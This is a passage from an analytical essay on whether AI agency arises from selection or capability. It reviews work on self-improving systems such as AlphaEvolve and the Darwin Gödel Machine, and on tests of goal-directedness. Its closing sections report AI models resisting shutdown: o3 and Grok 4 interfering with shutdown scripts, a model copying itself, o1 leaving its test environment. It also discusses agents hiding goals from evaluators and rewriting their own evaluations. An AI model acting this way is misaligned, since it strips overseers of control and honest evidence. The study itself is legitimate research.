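Boudry also contrasts the narrow, short-sighted targets of AI systems with the constant drives of animals. A reader commented below the essay that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods, and that these periods are getting longer. That seems fair, and it makes this part of the contrast a matter of degree. Boudry accepts that evolution in the wild could eventually give AI systems drives of their own.

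Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. Aristotle called bricks and beams hypothetically necessary, because they are necessary only if there is to be a house. Similarly, if people give an AI system a long task and too few resources to finish it, acquiring more resources can become necessary even though nobody asked for it. Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when a user's request combines badly with something the system can do. Fourie therefore takes an AI system's "goals" to be a description of how it functions, and thinks that people should manage instrumental goals instead of hoping to remove them like software bugs.

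Hypothetical necessity explains why a system would need certain means, but not how it comes to use them. The bacteria need resistance to survive, yet many populations die because they lack it. A system may acquire what it needs because something in it predicts the need, because the variants without it have disappeared, or by luck. Hypothetical necessity is consistent with all three, so we can't use it to determine which one occurred.

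The difference matters for Fourie's proposal to shorten AI systems' planning horizons. An agent that plans only an hour ahead has less reason to gather resources, but resource-grabbing like that of the coding agents on the shared server can spread even among models that don't plan at all.

### Three tests

You can often tell whether selection or goal-directed agency is at work by changing the future a system faces and observing what it does now.

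The first test is whether selection anticipates, which means responding to something that hasn't happened yet. Selection can produce behaviour that looks like foresight. Many trees shed their leaves as the days get shorter, before the first frost. A tree that does the same in a heated greenhouse is following a rule that worked for its ancestors, not predicting frost. Raymond Douglas makes a related point in *Optimisation*, contrasting bacteria becoming resistant with a hacker breaking into a secure system. Selected behaviour tends to go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, while a system guided by predictions can keep pursuing its goal there, as far as its understanding of the world allows.

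Another test is whether selection accepts a present loss for a later gain. A chess program may give up its queen because that lets it win three moves later. If someone adds a pawn that prevents the win, the program will keep its queen. Under selection, a loss can also come before a gain. In one of Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms, a mutation cut fitness by more than half just before the organism's line evolved the ability to compare two strings. But that mutation would have been just as likely if the comparison had earned no reward. Likewise, the line of Harris's program B would have started just as slowly if all its later descendants had been useless.

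It also matters whether the system can plan for a new situation within its own lifetime. Some bacteria switch on defences when they detect a drug that their ancestors often met. A cell can't invent a defence against a truly new drug, so the population's survival depends on some cell happening to have one. A chess program searches again within seconds of an unexpected move, though it considers only chess moves.

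Whether a family of AI models shows goal-directed agency depends on whether one tests the models or the process that improves them. The company selects versions each week using only that week's scores, so the same versions would survive this week even if the engineers announced that next month's problems would be completely different. A coding model in the middle of a six-hour repair may show much more goal-directed agency. It might take apart working code because it expects to find the fault underneath, and change its approach when an unfamiliar error appears.

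| | Bacterial population | Chess program | Weekly cull with random changes | Coding model that plans its repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it anticipate? | No | Yes, on the board | No | Yes, within the task |
| Does it accept a loss because of a later gain? | No | Yes, on the board | No | Sometimes |
| Can it make a new plan within one lifetime? | No | Yes, on the board | No | Yes, if the problem isn't too strange |

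The engineers would pass all three tests, since they pay for computers months before the models earn any money. A company as a whole therefore anticipates future results, even if its weekly cull involves no anticipation.

The tests also make it less urgent to decide what counts as selection. In the comments on Douglas's post, one commenter doubted that gradient descent counts, because it has no pool of competing candidates. Another replied that, like natural selection, it works locally and with little foresight. Either way, basic gradient descent fails the first two tests, because each step uses only current performance.

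### If agency is a matter of degree

None of this gives a sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. Demski lists a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program, and thinks that things become agent-like before they start searching through possible plans. Flint likewise describes a gradual progression from a ball that rolls into a valley to a robot that lifts the ball over a barrier. A defender of the objection could therefore make the weaker claim that selection has a small amount of agency.

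Calling selection a kind of goal-directed agency does little harm, as long as we don't measure agency and optimising power on the same scale. Given enough time, natural selection has produced eyes and brains, which no chess program could design, but it has far less foresight than a chess program. Structural capability growth requires only a process like this, which can be very good at raising capability while having very little agency.

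The difference also affects what will stop each of them. Two drugs together can defeat bacteria that would overcome either one alone. Likewise, if the company secretly replaces its test problems, it will catch the versions that memorised the old ones, because neither those versions nor the cull could prepare for the change. But a model that predicts how its evaluators behave might expect such a change and behave well whenever it suspects a test.

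Selection can also produce systems of this second kind. Douglas argues that every system guided by predictions ultimately came from a selective process, and describes AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as a mixture of the two. It looks ahead to find good moves, and training then makes it more likely to choose such moves in later games. A weekly cull could likewise fill the company with models that pass all three tests, even though the cull itself fails them.

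## Does AI development need an AI that aims to improve itself?

In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Writers on AI risk have mostly pictured this as one AI system that acts in the world and keeps rewriting itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very fast progress doesn't require such a system, because AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks. One program can search for better training algorithms, another can design chips and another can build tests. None of them has to be good at everything or improve itself. If AI can eventually do any task that people do, it can do all of these, and automating each one makes the rest easier to automate.

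Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. On this view, general intelligence is a service that develops new services. For example, a hospital could ask a development service for a program that reads a new kind of scan. The service could build, test and deliver the program without changing itself, and the program wouldn't need to be able to develop anything.

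AI can improve without aiming to improve itself if learning is separated from doing, though the two go together in people. Suppose a company has a thousand self-driving cars, each on the road for ten hours a day. In one day it collects 10,000 hours of driving data, which it can use to train a new version. It then tests that version and installs it in every car. A car that learned only from its own trips would need almost three years to gather as much experience. No car improves itself, and each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Drexler therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat self-modification as the normal way for AI to improve.

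Drexler also uses translation as an example. Unlike the book-translating system discussed earlier, his translation service receives a text, translates it and stops. It may know a lot of history and chemistry, since that helps with translation, but it has no goal beyond translating the text. He links instrumental goals to open-ended final goals about the indefinite future, and high intelligence doesn't by itself give a system such final goals.

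The argument is most doubtful on incentives. Drexler claims that self-transforming agents would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer clients little that the services don't. But someone who just wants more money could use an agent that earns it in any way it can find, with little supervision. Drexler presents the services model both as a description of AI development and as advice. If companies build such agents anyway, the description will be wrong, though the advice might still be good.

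### What selection acts on

In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler explains why people expect capable AI to behave like an animal. Every intelligence they knew before AI came from biological evolution, which selects among whole organisms. Animals must survive to reproduce, so their other abilities evolved because those abilities helped them survive and reproduce.

In machine learning, gradient descent adjusts parameters to reduce errors on training tasks, and researchers choose the architectures, training methods and data that produce useful systems. Unlike biological evolution, neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Research teams can also copy each other's ideas as soon as they are published, whereas bats can't acquire the wings of birds. AI systems already help to design and test other AI systems, and developers discard many of these systems along the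 way. Drexler concludes that automated research can speed up AI development without a lasting "self" doing the improving.

He allows that AI systems can pursue goals and even try to preserve themselves. He calls this "contingent agency" because it results from particular conditions, such as reinforcement learning in an environment, training on text about people who want power and fear death, and designs that keep a goal active for a long time. Developers can change these conditions, but a drive that came with intelligence would be much harder to remove.

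However, several of these conditions are common. Companies train language models on human text, and many also use reinforcement learning. If nearly every developer makes the same choices, agency could be normal in AI systems even though it depends on those choices.

Drexler also says the burden of proof is unequal. His opponents must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only needs to show that some safe designs exist. This is a good reply to the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but it is less helpful for estimating how likely catastrophe is, because that depends on which designs developers choose.

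His comparison of AI development to the breeding of domestic animals has a similar weakness. Breeders selected dogs and cattle for being useful and pleasant to live with, and he thinks AI companies select for much the same traits. The HUN-REN Centre drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with farm animals, because benchmarks reward cognitive ability and not docility. Companies probably select for both ability and docility, and the comparison doesn't show which pressure is stronger.

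### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works somewhat like the weekly cull, except that language models write the changes. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
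2. A language model suggests an edit.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program, usually on easy tests before hard ones.
4. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a varied collection and not just the top scorers.

The language model's suggestions are far better than random copying errors. Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms went through about 12 million variants per population, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions for much harder problems. In one illustration, the language model proposes a larger neural network because it predicts that the network will learn more complex features. In the Price equation, this foresight is part of the difference between a parent and its copy. Selection is still needed because many suggestions fail, and only testing shows which ones.

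AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and nobody had found a method of the same general kind that took fewer in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent.

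Another result shows how little agency the product can have. Google's data centres must constantly decide which machine should run which job. AlphaEvolve found a formula that gives each available machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because *m* is only 0.1. The job goes to the first machine, which leaves the second free for a job that needs a lot of memory. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

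AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by an average of 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so this is a feedback loop, but so far a weak one, since it would take 69 such savings in a row to halve the training time.

Google has since used the system more widely. By Google DeepMind's own account in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and it took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that used to take people months. The method doesn't depend on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

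AlphaEvolve used the same loop to shorten Gemini's training and to improve a model for running electricity grids, which now finds workable solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. Only the Gemini work counts as AI improving itself, and that is because of the task the engineers gave AlphaEvolve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a machine that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. This is almost exactly the self-improving agent that Omohundro described. But nobody managed to build a Gödel machine, because it is practically impossible to prove that a change to a real AI system will help.

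*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model never changes. In each round, a fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its test results, proposes an improvement and makes the change in a copy of its own program. The researchers' software then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive only if it can still edit code.

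After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 percent. A separate run raised the score on another benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Most of the improvements were sensible engineering, such as viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a language model choose the best one.

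The agents' gains carried over to another test and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot problems, which the system had never used to select it. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Without the archive, each change built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Like the weekly cull, the system can't identify which losses will lead to later gains, but it keeps the weaker agents, so later changes can still build on them.

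This system is an awkward case for Drexler's account of selection, because it keeps or discards whole agents, and discards any that can no longer produce modified copies. This process resembles biological evolution more than gradient descent does. But once an agent is in the archive, it stays there without doing anything and always has some chance of becoming a parent, so it would gain nothing by protecting itself.

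Several successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Harris's program B, which started slowly but had excellent descendants, would do well under this rule. But researchers would have built the emphasis on descendants into the process, whereas in Harris's model it emerged from competition.

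The original system is limited outside programming because, while becoming a better programmer helps an agent improve its own code, becoming a better poet wouldn't. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two parts in one program. One part does the task, and the other makes improvements and can rewrite both parts, including itself.

The researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted scientific papers, and on writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, it predicted 71 percent of the paper decisions correctly in the final test, compared with 63 percent for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored zero, but mainly because it gave its answers in the wrong format. With an improver that couldn't change, the typical run still scored zero at the end. The improvers that could change had added useful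 features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes worked.

Zhang and colleagues then moved improvers to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improver typically produced no improvement, while improvers from the earlier runs produced much better graders. This is evidence that a system can get better at improving AI, not only at the task it practised. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't evidence of runaway growth. Their language models never changed, and they used fixed sets of tasks.

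### Where the goals enter

People choose the target in all three systems:

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The user, by writing the evaluation function | The researchers, by choosing a coding benchmark | The researchers, by choosing the tasks and scores |
| What proposes changes? | Language models | The parent agent, guided by a fixed procedure | An improver that can rewrite itself |
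| What decides which variants to build on? | The rules of the database | A fixed rule | A fixed rule in the main experiments |

Setting the target can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only by seeing its results. Mathematicians also suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to state them.

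The prompts supply goals too. AlphaEvolve's language models receive a request to improve a program, and the improver in Hyperagents also receives the number of rounds remaining. A model given such a request may well plan, possibly for agents several generations later, and this can be goal-directed agency by the earlier tests. But the goal comes with the request, and nothing in the design gives the improver a reason to start another round after the last one ends.

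### When agents do the research

Suppose AI agents took over tasks that fill a quarter of the working time in a company's research and did them instantly. The other three quarters would still take as long as before, so research would go at most a third faster. The gain could be larger if the agents also did work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking the agents' work. Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on *r* in the earlier feedback equation, and the share of research done by AI doesn't measure *r*.

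Drexler wrote in 2019 that general-purpose, self-transforming agents would be possible products of AI research, not components of it. In experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, self-modifying agents are components, and the system did worse when an unchanging agent made all the modifications. That result seems to contradict his claim that putting the ability to do AI research inside such an agent would bring no performance advantage.

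His best reply is that the advantage comes from having a better developer, whether or not the developer works on itself. A company could use its best coding agent to improve a separate product, and replace that agent whenever a better one became available. The Hyperagents experiments favour this reply, because the part of the agent that makes improvements was useful for building something other than itself. When Zhang and colleagues moved their agents to mathematics grading, nearly all of the benefit came from that part and hardly any from the part that had done the earlier tasks.

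Drexler's central claim has therefore held up better than his prediction about components. Capability can grow through a research process in which no system aims to become more capable for its own sake. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, the process includes agents, so one can no longer defend the claim by saying that AI research uses only simple tools.

### Assigned improvement and wanted improvement

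Suppose a company asks an agent to make the training of its next model 1 percent faster. The agent runs experiments for six hours, finds a way and reports it. It worked on improving AI because it was assigned the task, just as another agent might fix a payroll program. An agent that wanted to become more capable would have its own reason to do this work, and might continue after the company stopped asking.

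In ordinary AI research, the two behave alike, because doing the task and making AI more capable amount to the same thing. The CoinRun agent posed the same problem until someone moved the coin. The company could do something similar by changing the assignment:

- It could ask for a smaller, weaker successor that runs on a phone.
- It could ask the agent to improve a competitor's open model instead of its own successor.
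- It could cancel the project halfway through.

An agent that only pursues assigned tasks should treat these like any other instructions. If the agent wanted its own line of models to become more capable, it would have a reason to do the first two jobs badly and to keep working after the cancellation. A clever agent might recognise the test and hide this goal, so good behaviour would be some evidence that the agent lacks it, but not proof.

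Longer assignments make the distinction less useful. An agent with six hours for a research task, like the translation system with a short deadline, has little reason to improve itself, but an agent with a year might do best by improving its own tools first. It would then seek more capability as an instrumental goal, although the company had only assigned it a research question. Unlike an agent that wants capability for its own sake, it would stop improving itself near the deadline, when further improvement would no longer help with the research. In the first months, though, the two could look identical. Whether training on long tasks also leaves a model with goals that outlast those tasks is a separate question.

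Longer tasks also give people fewer chances to notice what an agent is aiming for. A researcher who assigns one-day tasks and checks each result makes about 250 checks a year. With month-long tasks, the researcher makes 12, and between checks the agent decides which experiments to run, which failures to pursue and how much time to spend on its own tools. If people read only the final report, they can't tell whether the agent treated improvement as a job or as a goal of its own, because they will see a better model either way.

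People can still keep control of the target and the tests. In the structured agency architecture Drexler proposes, some AI systems draft plans and others assess them. People choose among the plans, and further systems carry out the chosen one with limited authority and resources. A month-long research project could work this way if the agent had to ask before changing its own tools or the tests used to judge its work. In their main Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents and the evaluation method fixed, but they have also made a first attempt at letting the system improve the rule. If a company also let its agents rewrite the evaluation, people's goals would influence the process only through the original assignment.

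## Do more capable AI systems become more goal-directed?

A company that wants a month of research done will probably prefer an AI system that can work for a month without help. That preference may lead companies to build agents, but it doesn't show whether capability itself brings goal-directedness. If capability does, then selecting systems each week only for high scores will eventually produce agents, and the arguments about instrumental goals will apply to them. Otherwise, people could have very capable systems that pursue no goals of their own, as long as they were willing to do without agents.

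### Tools and agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool. A tool AI works out which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows you the best one, but you do the driving. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

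The writer Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. A tool needs a person to act on its answers, which slows it down. If human supervision takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. People can also make the results worse. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

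Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would. Similarly, a neural network does better if it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decide to only answer questions.

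The economic argument is about what people will buy, and it would hold even if agents were no more capable than tools. The learning argument comes closer to the claim that capability brings agency, but it relies on counting almost any choice as an action. A network that gives more weight to some words in a sentence is making a choice by this definition, but it doesn't predict how that choice will affect anything outside the sentence. A program could choose its own training examples, become very good at predicting chemical reactions and still have no goal beyond the next prediction. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and doesn't show that a system has to be an agent to be highly capable.

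One can also reply that tools and agents specialise. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, and developers can turn such a model into an agent with a fairly small addition, so most of the capability would sit in a part that has no goals. But this is also a problem for those who want to rely on tools, because anyone with access to a capable tool can build an agent out of it. A simple program can prompt a language model for a plan, carry out the first step, feed the result back to the model and prompt it again.

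*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI might recommend that people let it act as an agent. If someone asks for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, the most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The risk is that people follow this advice. The title's "want" is misleading, since the tool loses nothing if they ignore the advice.

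### Hard tasks and coherent choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think training itself produces agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, AI systems tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers want this. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to repair broken tests.

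A calculation shows why training might make AI systems more goal-directed. Suppose a software repair has 20 steps, and each attempt at a step has a 10 percent chance of failing. A model that stops at the first failure completes 12 percent of its repairs, while a model that retries each failed step once completes 82 percent. If training rewards finished repairs, it will favour the second model, which will behave as if it wanted to finish, even if nobody intended to make it persistent.

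Here selection produces goal-directed agency, which makes a good case for a link between capability and agency. But the link depends on the task. A model that answers exam questions in a single attempt has no failed steps to retry, so training on such questions doesn't reward persistence in the same way. The repair model has only learned to keep going until the program works. Showing that it will also try to stay switched on afterwards would take a further argument.

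Coherence arguments are attempts to derive agency without assuming anything about training. A system might prefer novels to histories, histories to poems and poems to novels. If it owns a history, it will pay a dollar to swap it for a novel, another dollar to swap the novel for a poem, and a third to swap the poem for the original history. It ends up where it started, but three dollars poorer. A more capable system should avoid such losses. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this argument, systems will look more and more like agents that maximise something as they become more capable.

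The argument's weak point is that it doesn't specify what a coherent system maximises. A program that answers every question with "no" maximises a utility function that gives one point for each "no". Its choices are perfectly coherent, but they give it no reason to gather resources. To predict that a coherent system will seek power, one has to assume that its utility function ranks distant states of the world, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. The power-seeking theorems can't justify this assumption, because they start from it.

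### Does intelligence need values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claims that intelligence can't exist without some built-in way of valuing things. For example, an animal that spits out something bitter avoids the poison that would otherwise have killed it. Such reactions stand in for natural selection and also direct the animal's attention. Without them, Heylighen argues, an intelligent system would have too many possibilities to consider. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than anyone could ever check.

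Heylighen concludes that capability does not bring agency. Language models have absorbed human judgements about what is relevant and acceptable from their training texts, so they can be intelligent without any goals of their own. Users supply their goals. Unlike animals, they don't have to keep themselves alive, and he sees nothing in their training that would give them a desire for power.

He also rejects instrumental convergence. An agent that wanted to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list, including hurricanes, termites and sunspots, and then work out how its countermeasures interact, which no computer could do.

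His premise is plausible, since any system that acts in a complicated world has to ignore nearly all of it. But his objection to instrumental convergence would also imply that chess programs can't plan around obstacles. They can't check 4 × 10^88 games either, yet they find a plan, identify what stands in its way and deal with it. An agent can likewise identify an off switch as an obstacle without having a complete list of obstacles. The objection still supports the narrower claim that a model that draws its plans from human text will seldom produce plans that nobody would find acceptable. Experiments can measure how often it does.

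### Agency as something training has to add

Some AI safety researchers hold that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, such as considering long plans, comparing them by their results and adapting them when something changes. A system can have some of these without others. The human visual cortex, for example, solves very hard problems without pursuing goals of its own. Human ancestors needed both to understand the world and to act in it, which may be why people find it natural that the two go together. On this view, a language model could learn to answer questions that no person can answer without becoming much of an agent. Drexler similarly claims that agency in AI depends on how developers build it.

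The same researchers concede that developers have good reasons to train agents. An assistant that works out how to help is more useful than one that needs exact instructions, and competition between agents in training would reward longer and more flexible plans.

Both sides expect training on long, open-ended tasks to produce agents, but they disagree about whether a system can reach the highest levels of capability without such training. For the coding company, the question is whether a model that only predicts the right repair can become as good as one that spends six hours trying things out.

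Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect that AI can become more capable without becoming goal-directed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part produces theories that would account for the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system doesn't commit to one theory when several fit. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use it to speed up science, including AI safety research, and to restrain other AI systems. For example, if a coding agent proposed deleting a database, the Scientist AI could estimate a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and ordinary software that blocks any action with a risk above 1 percent would stop the deletion.

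Gwern's learning argument has some force here because science depends on experiments, and a system that chooses and runs its own should learn faster than one that only reads the results. Bengio and colleagues could answer that their system can estimate how informative each experiment would be and leave people to decide which ones to run. This would slow research down, but it wouldn't obviously limit what the system could eventually understand. However, their proposal only describes a design, which can't show that a non-agentic system would keep up with agents.

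### Measuring goal-directedness

If more capable models pursue goals more single-mindedly, a test should be able to detect it. The difficulty is that a model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best result its own abilities would allow. Their measure is

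(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to choose two of several blocks to build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and two random blocks give 15 centimetres on average. If a model would average 17 centimetres by using its measuring skills fully, but averages 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice. A model that measures poorly but uses its skills fully would score 1.

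A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres after one measurement and 0.2 centimetres after averaging sixteen. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated how high the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully while building.

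They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other block-building tasks, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

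Across the eight models, performance on the tasks was only weakly related to goal-directedness. GPT-4o, for example, built a given set of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. The ranking of the models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same from task to task and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that goal-directedness is a trait of the model and not just an effect of one task.

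The study covered only eight models, the newest from February 2025. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses. The score also measures how hard a model works towards a goal in its instructions, so a model could score 1 without having a goal of its own, as users of a coding agent would want. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for the dangerous kind of instrumental behaviour, so a rising score would be a reason to look more closely but would not prove danger.

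*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether information about an agent's goal can be read from the model's internal activity, as well as how the agent responds to changes in its environment. The agent coped well when changes left the difficulty the same and when it had to reach an instrumental goal first, but features that only looked like goals could distract it. An agent of this kind is goal-directed to a degree, and one can reduce that degree without making the task harder.

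### Do capable models fail coherently?

The classic worry about AI agents is that a very capable system will pursue the wrong goal, and do it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' failures look like that. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an error of 100, all of it variance. If it alternates between 100 and 120, bias and variance each contribute 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these cases.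 (For most of their tasks they used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice answers or software tests.)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer and produce more scattered errors, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

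The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

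Hägele and colleagues infer from this that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous critic RobertM objects that variance's share of the error doesn't measure the amount of variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a large model has 1 and 3, the share of variance rises from 25 to 75 percent. The large model then counts as more incoherent, even though its answers scatter less and lie much closer to the target. It is, in the ordinary sense, better at pursuing its goal.

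RobertM also thinks that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust. The same researcher preferred models whose errors are mostly variance, arguing that a bad goal is less dangerous if it changes from one run to the next. In a separate comment, a member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

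Even the effect of longer reasoning may not come from the models themselves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, answers reached through longer reasoning would vary more, whichever model produced them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

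The decomposition can't show whether more capable models are more goal-directed, because it measures only how errors divide between bias and variance, not how much a model gets right. It does provide evidence against the forecast that, as models improve, their remaining errors will mostly come from steadily pursuing something else. But the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because better models will then learn the wrong thing more exactly. Some of the variance can also be removed, since averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced it in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a file, but an agent can check more carefully before acting, and companies are training agents to complete longer tasks.

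### Tests of self-preservation

Other experiments look directly for instrumental goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this purpose and reports that a model told to make money sometimes tried to copy itself. Cases like this show that language models can take instrumental steps that nobody asked for, but not whether such steps become more common as capability grows.

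*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises the best-known tests of shutdown, which were run by Palisade Research. In these tests, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns that asking for the next one will start a script that shuts it down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown happen.

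An obvious objection is that the instructions didn't make clear whether the model should finish its list of problems or let a script stop it from doing so. A decorator hired to paint four rooms might likewise reset a timer set to cut the power after two, just to finish the job. The drop from 79 to 7 supports this objection, since one sentence removed most of the resistance.

Palisade replied with new tests in October 2025, in which it clearly instructed the models that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. By Chin's account, resistance fell but didn't disappear in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain part of the behaviour, perhaps most of it in some models, but they are a poor explanation of Grok 4's behaviour.

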